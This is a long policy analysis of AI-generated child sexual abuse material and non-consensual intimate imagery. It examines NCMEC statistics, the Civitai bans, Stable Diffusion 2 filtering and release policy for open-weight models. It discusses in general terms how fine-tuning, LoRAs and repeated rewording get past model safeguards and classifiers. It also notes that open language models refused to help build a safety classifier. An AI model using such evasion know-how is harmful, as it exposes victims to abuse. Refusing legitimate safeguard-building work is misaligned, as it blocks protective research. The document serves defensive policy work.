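The rows add up to about 1.43 million because NCMEC rounds its figures. Only the 7,000 reports in the third row, about half a percent of the total, are clearly about people who had made or possessed AI CSAM. NCMEC adds the next two rows to reach 182,000 reports of possessing, generating or trying to generate it.

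The largest of these groups, with 145,000 reports, is hard to interpret. NCMEC describes it on one page as using AI "to engage or alter" a file, and in *The Work Never Stops* (2026) as altering or manipulating files. The first description could include someone who uploads an existing abuse image to a chatbot without getting a new image back. If there is no text prompt, it may be impossible to tell what the person wanted.

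The total caused confusion because the reporting form had a single box for "Generative AI", which companies ticked for very different reasons, as Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. In July 2025 the New York Times cited 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon filed 380,000 of these reports and OpenAI filed 75,000.

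Bloomberg found in January 2026 that all of Amazon's reports came from automatic scans that compared its training data with a database of known abuse images. Amazon said none of the material it reported was AI-generated. It had set the scan to accept loose matches, which produced many false positives, so some of the files probably weren't abuse material. The reports were of little use to the police because they left out the files and where Amazon had found them. Amazon says it warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

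Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the New York Times had added a correction the day after its original story, but the correction mentioned only attempts to create material, not training data. After Bloomberg's discovery, the account of the MIT method in July 2026 and Tangermann's article in October still mistakenly described the 1.5 million reports as reports of AI-generated material.

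Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". NCMEC's later breakdown supports this for finished images, but not for possession, generation, attempts and altered files, which account for 182,000 reports.

Even without the two training-data rows, about 318,000 AI-related reports remain for 2025, nearly five times the total for 2024. But companies' reporting also changed. OpenAI made about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as in the same period a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*. A company will report more if it gains users, starts accepting uploaded pictures or scans more carefully, even if the proportion of abusive users stays the same.

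NCMEC's count of files is a better guide to finished images. Its staff categorised 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. Even if they had categorised all of these in 2025, the total would be only about 1 percent of the 14.6 million files they labelled that year. This fits the IWF's description of AI material as a small share. Companies marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated over the same three years, so a count based on their labels would have missed more than 90 percent of the files NCMEC's staff identified.

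### From a picture to the model that made it

Before attributing an image to a model, an investigator has to establish that AI made it, which is increasingly difficult with realistic material. IWF analysts can sometimes recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and that the scene never happened.

New tools may help with this first step. In November 2026 OpenAI released a detection program, free to vetted organisations, that signals whether abuse material may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes it as the first widely available program of this kind. If many organisations adopt it, their counts of AI CSAM may rise because they recognise more of it. But knowing that AI made a picture doesn't reveal which model made it.

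Some image files contain a record of the model, software and LoRAs that produced them. Offenders often remove this record, and many pictures are made with more than one tool. An offender might generate a picture with a community checkpoint and a LoRA, change the face with an editing tool and then animate the result with a video model. Police may find all of these tools on a seized computer, but they can examine only the computers of people they have caught.

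### Why nobody knows open models' share

Hotlines and companies describe offenders' tools very differently because they detect different people. Analysts who search forums that ban cloud services will mostly find material made with open models. Companies can report only what happens on their own services, so someone who uses a model privately appears in their reports only after uploading something.

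Suppose people make N_o abusive images with open models and N_c with closed ones, and that an organisation detects a fraction d_o of the first and d_c of the second. The share of open models among the images it detects is then

d_o·N_o / (d_o·N_o + d_c·N_c)

If half of AI CSAM comes from open models, and forum analysts detect 5 percent of the images from open models and 1 percent of those from closed ones, 83 percent of the images they find will come from open models. If companies detect 1 percent of the images from open models and 20 percent of those from closed ones, only about 5 percent of the images they find will come from open models. These detection rates are invented, but nobody knows the real ones. The IWF says that a substantial amount of AI CSAM is on offline devices or in encrypted networks that it can't see, and that its figures underestimate the true scale.

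Combining the two kinds of source wouldn't solve the problem, because they count different things. The IWF counts images and videos that meet a legal definition, while NCMEC counts reports, each of which may contain many files or none. Grok produced an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of apparent minors within 12 days, nearly three times the IWF's total for 2025, but many of those images may not meet the IWF's criteria. The decoys on Hugging Face recorded requests and produced no images.

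Some tools are also hard to classify as open or closed. A nudifier app may run an open model on its own servers, so its customers use the model without having access to its weights. Neither label fully describes such an app, because it depends on an open model but its operator could have refused the requests. Outsiders often can't tell which model the app uses.

Even a reliable figure for the share of AI CSAM made with open models wouldn't show how much abuse those models cause. If the share were 80 percent, some of the people who made that material might otherwise have used a closed service or an older model, while others might have made nothing. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls the arrival of open-source diffusion models in 2021 and 2022 a "significant step-change". The forum evidence makes this persuasive, because many of these offenders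 avoid closed services on principle and would have had few good alternatives. But this is a judgement about what would have happened without any open models, and it doesn't show how much abuse withholding or better protecting the next one would prevent.

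## What changed when a model was filtered or a platform banned models

Changes by two companies to the supply of open image models serve as natural experiments in how users respond. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, trained on data filtered for adult content, while version 1 stayed available. People made far less sexual material with version 2 than with version 1, mainly because few people used version 2 at all. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. This removed them from the largest platform, but users copied thousands of them to another one. No study has measured whether either change reduced the total amount of abuse.

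### Stable Diffusion 2

Stability AI trained version 2 on part of LAION-5B, after removing adult pictures with the dataset's own NSFW filter. Kamachee and colleagues later compared how people on Civitai had used versions 1 and 2. Their searches for pictures with the words "nsfw", "nude" and "naked" returned 179,345 results for version 1 and 128 for version 2, a ratio of about 1,400 to one. The real gap is probably larger, because the site stops counting at 100,000 and one of the searches for version 1 reached that limit. The researchers also found 37,075 NSFW models built on version 1 and 186 built on version 2, a ratio of 199 to one.

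The paper presents this as a success for data filtering. But a model can have few NSFW variants because people rarely choose it for that purpose or because people rarely choose it at all. The counts of models allow a rough separation of the two. Let S be the number of ordinary models that people have built on a version, and r the number of NSFW models for each ordinary one. The number of NSFW models is then S·r, and the gap between the versions is

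(S₁·r₁) / (S₂·r₂) = (S₁/S₂) × (r₁/r₂)

Kamachee and colleagues report that the ratio of NSFW models to ordinary models (r) was 0.49 for Stable Diffusion version 1 and 0.20 for version 2. Dividing the NSFW counts by these ratios gives the number of ordinary models. The table also includes Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a later version.

| Version | NSFW models | NSFW models per ordinary model | Ordinary models (calculated) |
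|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Version 1 had about 81 times as many ordinary models as version 2, and 2.45 times as many NSFW models for each ordinary one. Multiplying these gives the 199-fold gap in NSFW models. The difference in popularity therefore accounts for much more of the gap than the difference in how readily users turned each version to NSFW purposes. The picture counts can't be split this way because the paper has no matching count of ordinary pictures.

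By these figures, a third of all version 1 models are NSFW, but Wei and colleagues found only 9 percent across Civitai in 2023. The two studies must be using different definitions of NSFW. This matters little for the comparison between versions as long as Civitai's search treats all versions alike.

### How much of the gap the filter caused

The filter's effect could be larger or smaller than the factor of 2.45. It could be smaller because people who wanted sexual pictures had a reason to stay with version 1, which would have left version 2 with users who were less interested in them. The two versions would then differ even if the filter had made nothing harder. The effect could also be larger, because a filtered model needs an add-on to produce nudity and an unfiltered one may not, so counting add-ons could overstate how much the filtered model was misused.

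The filter may also have caused some of the 81-fold difference in popularity. One Reddit user quoted in the paper wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it "can not generate any NSFW content". If many people left for that reason, the filter did much more to keep version 2 out of NSFW use than the smaller factor suggests.

But users also complained that version 2 was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Its new text encoder may have learned fewer names, and variants that people had made from version 1 didn't carry over to it. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that the model's design and the community's tastes may have contributed. A model that depicts celebrities poorly would be less useful for NCII even if it could draw nudity.

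Filtering version 2 probably had little effect on the total number of NSFW models. If the people who built on version 2 had made NSFW models at version 1's rate, they would have made about 456 instead of 186. The 270 extra models would equal less than 1 percent of the NSFW models built on version 1. An unfiltered version 2 might have attracted many more users, but a lot of them would have come from version 1, where they could already make the same kind of material. The counts are therefore evidence that people misused the filtered model less, but not that overall misuse of image generators fell.

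### After version 2

Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI returned to unfiltered data for SDXL, and the NSFW ratio rose to 0.69, higher than for version 1. The ratio's fall after filtering and rise after the filter's apparent removal are consistent with filtering discouraging NSFW use, though this is only a partial check.

However, SDXL also produced better pictures, which would attract people who wanted realistic nudity as well as everyone else. In the tests by Li and colleagues, most of the pictures SDXL made from harmful prompts were safe. A model can apparently have fairly good default safety and still become a favourite base for NSFW variants.

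Users moved on from Stable Diffusion 1 when they found something they preferred. *Monet*, the study of harmful models on eight platforms, identified the base model of 22,135 of them. About 64 percent used SDXL or one of its community descendants, such as Illustrious and Pony, and 22 percent used Stable Diffusion 1 or 2. More than a third of the harmful models in the study involve copyright or other intellectual property, so these are not shares of sexual models alone. Still, they show that later releases matter even when an old unprotected model exists. A filter on SDXL might have mattered more than the one on Stable Diffusion 2, because people wanted to use SDXL.

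The same data can't show whether recent safety tuning works. People built 116 of the harmful models on FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs had tuned against abuse, 148 on Qwen-Image, for which Alibaba has described data filtering but no comparable tuning, and 830 on Z-Image. Qwen-Image and the largest FLUX.2 model need far more powerful computers than Z-Image does, which could explain both low numbers. Without counts of ordinary models for all three, it is impossible to tell whether fewer people built on FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image or whether those who did were less likely to build harmful models.

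### Ten families of open video models

A training-data filter won't necessarily have the effect claimed for Stable Diffusion 2. In its technical report for the video model Wan 2.1, Alibaba describes filtering all the training data by NSFW score, but doesn't say how strict the filter was or how much it removed. The Wan 2.x models nevertheless became the leading open models for NSFW video.

Kamachee and colleagues chose ten families of general-purpose video models, each released in 2024 or later and downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They looked for ways to count how people used each family on more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most didn't allow it. They used six Reddit forums, three of them for NSFW content, as well as Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. On each, they searched for the models' names and calculated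 each family's share of the ordinary results and of the NSFW results.

The paper then divides the NSFW share by the ordinary share. Wan scores 1.04 for videos on Civitai, but this understates the preference for using it for NSFW videos, because a model that accounts for 91 percent of ordinary videos can't score above 1.10. The last column of the table avoids this limit by comparing Wan with all the other families combined. For Civitai videos, that gives (94.1/90.6) ÷ (5.9/9.4), or about 1.6.

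| What the search counted | Wan's share of ordinary results | Wan's share of NSFW results | NSFW results per ordinary result, compared with the other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions on Reddit | 16% | 40% | 3.6 times |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41% | 62% | 2.3 times |
| Videos on Civitai | 91% | 94% | 1.6 times |

Wan's users were more inclined towards NSFW content than other models' users, by every count. But Wan dominated NSFW video on Civitai mostly because it dominated video of all kinds there. On Reddit, Stable Video Diffusion was ahead of Wan, with 46 percent of the NSFW results.

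Search results are a crude measure of use. A complaint about Wan counts as much as a video made with it. Some search terms, including "mochi" and "cosmos", are also everyday words. A picture of a galaxy could count as ordinary use of the video model Cosmos and make that model look less popular for NSFW content than it is. Small changes in method also seem to affect the scores. Wan's Reddit score is 2.54 in one version of the paper and 1.39 in another.

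NSFW video is also only a proxy for NCII. A later study, *From Celebrities to Anyone*, avoids this problem by examining 8,203 videos that members of the online community devoted to sexual fakes posted over 41 days in early 2026. A commercial detection program attributed 66.5 percent of them to Wan. The program may have misattributed some videos, but the result strongly suggests that the leading model for NSFW video was also the leading model for abuse.

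Neither study shows why Wan's filter didn't prevent this. It may have let through a lot of nudity, or users may have added LoRAs that restored what it removed. Most of the community's videos also started from a photograph of the victim, which supplies much of the information needed to make the video. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details and got no answer. They also wrote to the other nine developers, but only the makers of CogVideoX replied, saying they had done some filtering and testing.

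The developers of three other families in the study, CogVideoX, Cosmos and Mochi 1, also reported filtering their data. All three had a smaller share of the NSFW results than of the ordinary ones wherever the study measured them. Results were mixed among the six families whose developers reported no filtering. This is slight evidence that filtering works, but the counts are rough, the sample is tiny, and a developer may filter data without reporting it.

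The counts were also a poor predictor of later misuse. In November 2025 Kamachee and colleagues used their Reddit method to score Grok's video generator at 0.58, far below Wan. Weeks later, people used Grok's image editing to sexualise strangers on a scale that no open model is known to have matched so quickly.

### Civitai's bans

Civitai restricted content showing real people in stages. Between 17 and 22 August 2024, it banned paid requests for depictions of real people. On 23 April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it banned self-harm content and several kinds of extreme sexual content. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it also stopped people from making money on content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

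Later in May, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new regulations in the United States and Europe. Civitai's card processor stopped handling its payments on 23 May, according to LA Weekly.

Civitai's ban on requests for real people seems to have had limited effect. Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests on the site when they wrote their paper, well after the ban. Some of these may have been old requests that Civitai never deleted, so they don't show how often people posted new ones. The study's data run from ten months before the ban to five months after it, but the paper doesn't compare the rates for the two periods.

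Civitai's earlier measures had also been patchy. The site put a notice on some requests for models of real people, stating that only non-sexual images were allowed and explaining how the person depicted could ask for removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86 percent of the non-explicit requests but only 58 percent of the explicit ones. People could no longer commission a model of an actress, but they could still download one, and uploaders kept adding more.

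Civitai's ban on models of real people went much further. In January 2025 the site hosted about 34,000 of them, with sample pictures, download counts and a search engine. 404 Media expected their removal to make it significantly harder to produce non-consensual intimate imagery, "at least temporarily".

### Copies on Hugging Face

In early May, when Civitai signalled that changes were coming, its users began organising on Discord to archive models. The copying accelerated when Civitai gave the original uploaders a short period before it removed the banned models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that by July users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

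That is about one in seven of the real-person models that Civitai had hosted in January. Most of the models may have become hard to find, but people may have chosen the most popular ones to save. They may also have stored others on different sites or kept them on their own computers, since the ban did not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

The models broke Hugging Face's rules, but Transformer found them still on the site more than a week after 404 Media's report. One was for making sexual images of an actress, who looked like a teenager in the sample pictures. It had been on the site for almost five months, so someone had uploaded it before Civitai's ban. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links, the company removed some of the models and left others. It didn't ban the handful of users who had uploaded most of them, and Transformer soon found more models from the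 same accounts.

The copies were concentrated enough for a determined host to find. Wang and colleagues followed links from an archive site that lists models from many platforms, and traced 3,820 files of harmful models to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. A third of the repositories held more than 100 model files, and two held the same 9,982 files. Four-fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one, and only 12 percent carried Hugging Face's label for adult material. A company that relies on user reports will miss many files like these, but it could search for exact copies of files it has already removed.

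Wang and colleagues also found 997 harmful models that Civitai had removed but that people could still get through the archive, 12 percent of the harmful models listed there. Nobody outside Civitai knows what share of banned models survived, because the total number it removed isn't known. In the community studied in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 63 percent of the models that members shared and that were listed on an archive had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available to download.

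### Fewer easy places to go

Many Civitai users also moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July 2025 Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models too, again because of payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that creators were running out of easy places to host these models. Because two large platforms had acted within about two months, this case resembles the later British piracy blocks, which covered many sites, more than the block on The Pirate Bay alone. The important difference is that users had already saved copies of the models.

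A model may still lose much of its audience when it moves to another site. In Wang and colleagues' data, harmful models averaged 1,549 downloads on Civitai, 172 on SeaArt and 3 on Tensor.Art. These averages exaggerate the difference in audience, because Tensor.Art lets people generate pictures on the site without downloading anything. They also cover different models on each site, so they don't show what happened to any one model after it moved.

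Some people can use these models without finding the files. Wang and colleagues matched 3,930 of the harmful models they studied, including 151 of real people, to two commercial services that run models for paying developers. More than a third of the 3,930 had come from the archive. An app builder could therefore offer such a model to customers without hosting it or owning a suitable computer. The services don't publish usage figures, so it isn't known how much these models were used.

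### The missing before-and-after measurement

A good test of Civitai's ban would compare how much NCII people made before and after it. The available counts measure other things, and most start or stop at the wrong time.

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring whether stricter rules reduced uploads. Among the harmful models they found on Civitai, 451 dated from April 2025 and 446 from May, which is weak evidence that the rules hardly slowed new uploads. Civitai announced its ban on real-person models only later in May, so the comparison barely tests the ban. It also covers every kind of harmful model in the study, most of which the new rules didn't mention. And the researchers updated their collection until May 2026. Any model that Civitai had deleted by then would be missing from the Civitai count, so a real fall in prohibited uploads might not appear in it.

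The same study found a sudden jump in the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after the first set of new rules. That date appeared on 79 percent of the harmful models listed there that month. Wang and colleagues describe this as a mass migration and suggest that the new policy influenced where developers put their models. But the archive itself copies listings from other platforms, so a single import by one person could have produced the whole jump. The jump is therefore better evidence of how fast someone can copy a repository than of how many developers moved.

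*It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined whether activity had moved to a forum where people request and share sexual fakes. The sharing of models and other tools there rose briefly in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban, which the study suggests may reflect a move from Civitai. One user asked where to find LoRAs beyond those in an existing list. Three-quarters of the requests for resources were for tools that let people make images themselves.

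This fits with displacement but doesn't establish it. The forum's published request data begin on 9 June 2025, after the ban, so the peak can't be compared with earlier levels. Several other things also happened at about the same time. *From Celebrities to Anyone* notes that a prominent marketplace for sexual fakes closed on 4 May, and its users may have moved to the forum. Tensor.Art introduced its restrictions in July, just as the sharing rose. A brief rise might even mean the bans worked, if people who used to find a model with a simple search now had to ask strangers for it.

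Many requests on the forum for finished pictures and videos, rather than models, went unanswered, so people who lacked the skill to make fakes couldn't rely on the forum to provide them. Obstacles might therefore deter some casual misusers, but the study can't show how many of those whose requests went unanswered gave up and how many found a nudifier app.

The ban also targeted a form of abuse that was becoming less important. Most of the real-person models on Civitai depicted celebrities. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, 56 percent of the sexual fakes depicted people who weren't public figures, as did 60 percent of the videos among them. Making a fake from a single photograph doesn't require a likeness model, so people could still have done it even if the ban had erased every copy of those models.

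## What the evidence implies for release policy

Developers who publish weights have good reason to filter their training data and tune their models, but these measures mainly protect ordinary users, app builders and the people whom casual misusers would target. Few safeguards built into the weights will delay a determined adversary for long, so the decision that affects such a person most is whether to publish a new capability at all. Hosting platforms and app builders control the places where casual misusers look for tools. Since 2 December 2026, European Union law has also required the providers of many image tools to have safeguards.

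### Filters, tuning and tests before release

Filtering training data need not take much computing power. Casper and colleagues describe a filter for a language model's training text that used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. With image models, filtering out nudity can lead people who want legal adult content to keep using older models, as probably happened with Stable Diffusion 2. A filtered model therefore does more good if it is better than older models in other ways, so that people switch to it.

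Safety tuning is most useful when people will use the model through a website that someone else runs. If hobbyists and companies are likely to customise the model, whether the tuning survives customisation matters more than how well it scores on the untouched model.

Tests of the model as supplied don't show what it can do after someone modifies it. Kamachee and colleagues argue that tests of open weights have to include hostile fine-tuning, because modified versions account for much of the misuse. In a useful test, the developer would fine-tune the new model on lawful adult pictures for periods ranging from ten minutes of computing to a week, record how often it then produced a convincing result, and do the same with the best open model already available. If the two models succeeded equally often, publishing the new one would add little to what adversaries have. If the new one succeeded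 much more often, its safeguards would not have contained the risk, and the developer would have a reason to delay release.

Few developers describe such measures. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports and licences of ten popular families of open video models. The table shows how many of the ten families have documents that mention each measure, even in a single sentence.

| Measure | Families that mention it |
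|---|---|
| A reference to NCII in the licence | 5 |
| Filtering of training data | 4 |
| Safety tuning | 1 |
| Tests for sexual content | 1 |
| Tests after fine-tuning | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 |

The most common measure, a line in the licence, is also the easiest for a private user to ignore. The documents for two families, LTX-Video and SeedVR2, mention none of the six measures. Kamachee and colleagues looked only at reports in English, and some developers probably do more than they publish. But developers that publish nothing about their safeguards also attract less criticism, because critics have less to examine. Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to stay rare, and a reporting rule for all developers would remove the disadvantage of disclosing.

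### Saying what a safeguard is for

A claim that a model is "safe" can mislead an app builder into leaving out a safety checker, or a legislator into thinking that open release no longer carries a risk. Developers could avoid this by reporting a separate result for each kind of user. Ordinary users need to know how often harmless prompts produce unwanted pictures. App builders also need to know how often abusive requests succeed on the unmodified model, and whether ordinary customisation changes that rate. For determined adversaries, the relevant figures are the number of pictures and the amount of computing time needed to restore what the developer removed.

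Black Forest Labs comes closest, because it admits that it has not directly measured resistance to fine-tuning. That admission is more useful than another benchmark score, because it shows that the company has no evidence of protection against users who fine-tune the model.

When testing for AI CSAM, most developers have to use harmless stand-ins or tests that produce no images, although some governments have started to change the law to allow direct testing.

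### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages. Kamachee and colleagues describe a sequence in which users first send prompts to the developer's server. Users can then fine-tune the model there, while the developer monitors what they train it to do. Next, the developer publishes some of the network's layers and keeps the rest on its server, so nobody can generate an image without connecting to it. Finally, if nothing alarming has happened, the developer releases the full model.

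The advantage of going slowly is that a developer can reverse every step except the last. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot model GPT-4o after outside tests found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have withdrawn its open language model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading it more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

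A developer can learn a lot from staged release about ordinary users and careless misusers, but little about determined adversaries, many of whom avoid company servers on principle and wait for the weights. A trial period with little misuse is therefore weak evidence about what these adversaries will do once the weights are out, and the developer still needs to fine-tune the model itself. Running servers and reviewing logs also costs money, which is why Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release may burden academics and small developers more than large companies.

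### What hosting platforms can do

Platforms can screen models when people upload them and search for abusive ones already on the site. The easiest check is for exact copies of files the platform has removed. Classifiers that read a LoRA's weights could find abusive models with innocent names, although so far researchers have tested them mostly on models they made or selected themselves. Deleting every model with a suspicious word in its title would mostly remove the work of people who had done nothing wrong.

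Likeness models need a different rule, because neither the file nor the sample pictures show whether the person depicted consented. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), a policy paper from a European non-profit, calls for a mandatory request for consent before a system depicts a real person. A platform could ask uploaders for proof of consent and reject likeness models without it. Some people would forge the proof, but the rule would remove most models of actresses and influencers without anyone having to guess the uploader's motives.

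These measures mainly affect casual misusers, who then have to look harder for models. Determined adversaries are less affected because they keep copies. The measures also affect app builders whose businesses depend on likeness models, because they lose a convenient supplier.

Platforms that run models for visitors, as Hugging Face does with Spaces, can do more, because visitors can't delete a filter. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* describes a classifier, now available on the site, that is meant to make filtering easy. It reads an editing request and estimates the risk that it would undress or sexualise the person in the picture. The classifier has about 270 million parameters, so it can run on modest hardware with little delay. The card presents it as a minimal step that should make abuse considerably harder, and mentions the new European rules as one reason for it.

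On 971 test prompts, 70 of them risky, the classifier had an F1 score of about 0.92. F1 combines the share of risky prompts that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A score of 0.92 could mean about six missed prompts and six false alarms. If the classifier performed as well on the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded, it would miss about 52 of the 655 requests to undress or sexualise someone.

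The classifier would probably do worse on real prompts. Its training prompts were mostly English, while the recorded requests came in 33 languages. An AI model wrote most of the risky examples, and real prompts will differ, according to the card. People can also reword a blocked request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 8 percent chance of getting through, someone who made nine attempts would have a 53 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting repeated risky requests would therefore make the classifier much more useful.

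The program reads only text, so it can't distinguish a photograph of a child from one of a consenting adult, or from a drawing. Its makers also found that its accuracy varied with gender. Large open language models refused to write the risky examples they needed, so they used a version of Grok. Safety tuning can therefore get in the way of people who are building safeguards, a small drawback that the benchmarks don't measure.

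Whether builders use a filter may matter more than how accurate it is. The classifier's page showed 28 downloads in a month. One download can serve many visitors, and the classifier may have been new, but builders also largely ignored the older Stable Diffusion checker. If Hugging Face put a filter in every image-editing Space by default and required builders to ask before removing it, the filter would cover Spaces whose builders had never thought about safety.

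### What app builders can do

An app builder can check the request, the uploaded photograph and the result. Checking the photograph can stop face swaps, which safeguards in the weights would miss. Checking the result catches unwanted images from harmless prompts, which matters to ordinary users, as well as images from abusive prompts that the prompt filter missed. If the prompt filter missed 8 percent of abusive requests and an image checker independently missed 20 percent, 1.6 percent would get past both. The same unusual requests may fool both, however, which would make the combined figure higher.

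Builders also have to decide how much harmless use to block. A shop that lets customers try on swimwear virtually needs different settings from a site that makes greeting cards. This is an argument for leaving the final check to the builder, who knows what customers use the product for, instead of tuning one model for every purpose.

None of this works against a developer who wants to sell a tool that digitally undresses people in photos. Only app stores, hosting companies, payment companies, search engines and the courts can hinder that developer.

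The table brings together the likely effects of each choice.

| Choice | Ordinary users | App builders | Casual misusers | Determined adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and safety tuning | Fewer unwanted pictures, some lost abilities | Less for their own checks to catch | Some fail and give up | Usually minutes of extra work |
| Staged release | Have to wait for private use | Work through the developer's server at first | Meet a monitored service first | Have to wait, unless another model will do |
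| Withholding weights | Lose private and offline use | Depend on the developer's prices and rules | Face whatever filters the developer runs | Lose the new capability until someone else publishes it |
| Removing abusive models | Hardly affected | Lose a supplier if they sell likenesses | Have to search harder | Use saved copies |
| Filters in hosted tools and apps | Occasional false refusals | Some cost, fewer complaints | Plain requests mostly fail | Use a private computer |

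Testing under fine-tuning helps the developer decide which of the choices in the table are worth making, but it protects nobody by itself, so the table doesn't include it.

### The case for continued open release

One of the best arguments for releasing weights is that safety research needs them. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the state of the art. Research on image safeguards depends on open weights just as heavily. Every experiment described above on erasing nudity, undoing the erasure or detecting abusive LoRAs needed weights the researchers could change.

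Supporters of restriction can reply that researchers need access but the general public does not, so a developer could give the weights only to vetted universities. But the developer would then choose who examines its model, and could leave out the most critical researchers. The substitution argument also applies to research. If old models that are already public are good enough for most abuse, they are good enough for most research on methods, but they don't help someone who wants to audit the newest model.

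Open-weight models also offer privacy. Someone who edits family photographs, pictures of a medical condition or erotic pictures of a consenting partner may not want a company to keep copies, and running the model at home prevents that. It also gives offenders the safety from detection that they value most, and no known technique provides this privacy without also shielding offenders. Nobody has measured how many people use open models for privacy, so their interest is hard to weigh against the harm.

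People who make legal adult or artistic work depend on open models because many closed services refuse nudity of any kind. Kamachee and colleagues want much stronger safeguards but accept that sexual image models could have ethical and consensual uses. One could imagine a model that draws invented nude adults but never real people. In practice, editing models are useful for restoring portraits or changing backgrounds because they can keep a face unchanged. A model that can also draw nudity can combine the two abilities to make nude images of real people, and developers would have to block that combination while preserving each ability.

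Small developers and users also have an interest in not depending on a few large companies. Kamachee and colleagues list spreading power among more people as a benefit of open weights. AlgorithmWatch supports the European ban on abusive tools but warns that overregulation could endanger open-source development. It also asks for continuous monitoring, which partly conflicts with that warning because developers can monitor models on their own servers but not on other people's computers.

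The burden on small developers is a good reason to avoid rules that require servers, lawyers and a large safety staff, but a weaker reason to oppose filtering or a published fine-tuning test. The most popular base models come mainly from companies that spend heavily on training, and a test that runs on one graphics card would add little to their costs. A law could place the heavier duties on developers of widely used base models and exempt hobbyists who publish, for example, a LoRA for watercolour styles.

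### The case for restriction

The people in the pictures bear the harm but had no say in the model's release. Most remedies begin only after somebody has made or shared an image. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) make this argument about women in politics in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites linked to sexual deepfakes for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 whom they describe as depicted in or associated with such material. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

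The phrase "associated with" covers several kinds of search result. Shultz and colleagues found manipulated sexual pictures of eight members, all women, that were still online. For 22 members, they found pages that put a link to an undressing tool beside the person's biography or portrait. Other results were old search entries whose content may have disappeared or never existed. The number of members with confirmed pictures is therefore much lower than the headline figure. But a page that invites visitors to undress a named politician is harmful even if nobody has used the tool, and the search would have missed pictures that people shared privately.

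Shultz and colleagues conclude that regulation should move closer to the source. They want the European ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the pages that lead visitors to undressing tools. They also propose requiring app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve, and requiring search engines to remove a site's results after the authorities seize it.

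Restricting new models leaves the old ones in circulation. This common objection is a serious one to withholding weights, but a much weaker one to the measures that Shultz and colleagues propose, because an undressing app that runs on a model from 2022 still needs a host, a payment service and some way for customers to find it. Shultz and colleagues' evidence also concerns the harm rather than the tools that caused it, so it supports action against nudifier services more directly than it supports limits on open weights.

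Another objection is that a developer who holds back will only lose users to one who doesn't. Kamachee and colleagues reply that this reasoning encourages a race to the bottom. If each developer expects a rival to publish within weeks, one of them will publish earlier than any of them would have chosen alone. A rule can prevent that only if it binds developers in China, Europe and the United States at the same time. Developers who sell in a large market such as the European Union have a reason to comply wherever they are based, but those who give their weights away and have no customers there have less reason to.

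### Why the first release matters most

The case for withholding is strongest when no open model can yet do what the new one does. Let C_before be the adversary's lowest cost for a certain kind of picture with the models already available, and C_new the cost with the new model, after any fine-tuning. The release saves the adversary

max(0, C_before − C_new)

Suppose a convincing video of a named person takes 40 hours of skilled work, and the first open model able to make one reduces this to one hour. A second, slightly better model then reduces the time to 50 minutes, which saves an adversary only ten more minutes per video, compared with 39 hours for the first. Withholding the first model would have prevented nearly all of the change, but once it has been released, withholding the second prevents very little, however harmful that model looks when tested alone.

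Ordinary users of the second model also gain only its improvement on the first. But the harm from a first release is harder to correct than a delay, because a developer can't recall published weights. Waiting is therefore most valuable while people are still uncertain about what a new capability will do. Once an equally capable model without safeguards is public, a developer learns less by waiting and can prevent much less harm.

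The surge in AI abuse videos in 2025 seems to have followed this pattern, since unprotected image models were no substitute for the new ability to generate video.

A developer should therefore ask whether the model can do something that no existing open model can do at a similar cost, including after fine-tuning. A higher position on a general ranking doesn't show this. The new ability might be reproducing a recognisable face from one photograph, adding a matching voice, or running on a phone. Some abilities appear only when other people build on a release, as happened with DreamBooth and Stable Diffusion, so even careful testing before release can underestimate what the model will make possible.

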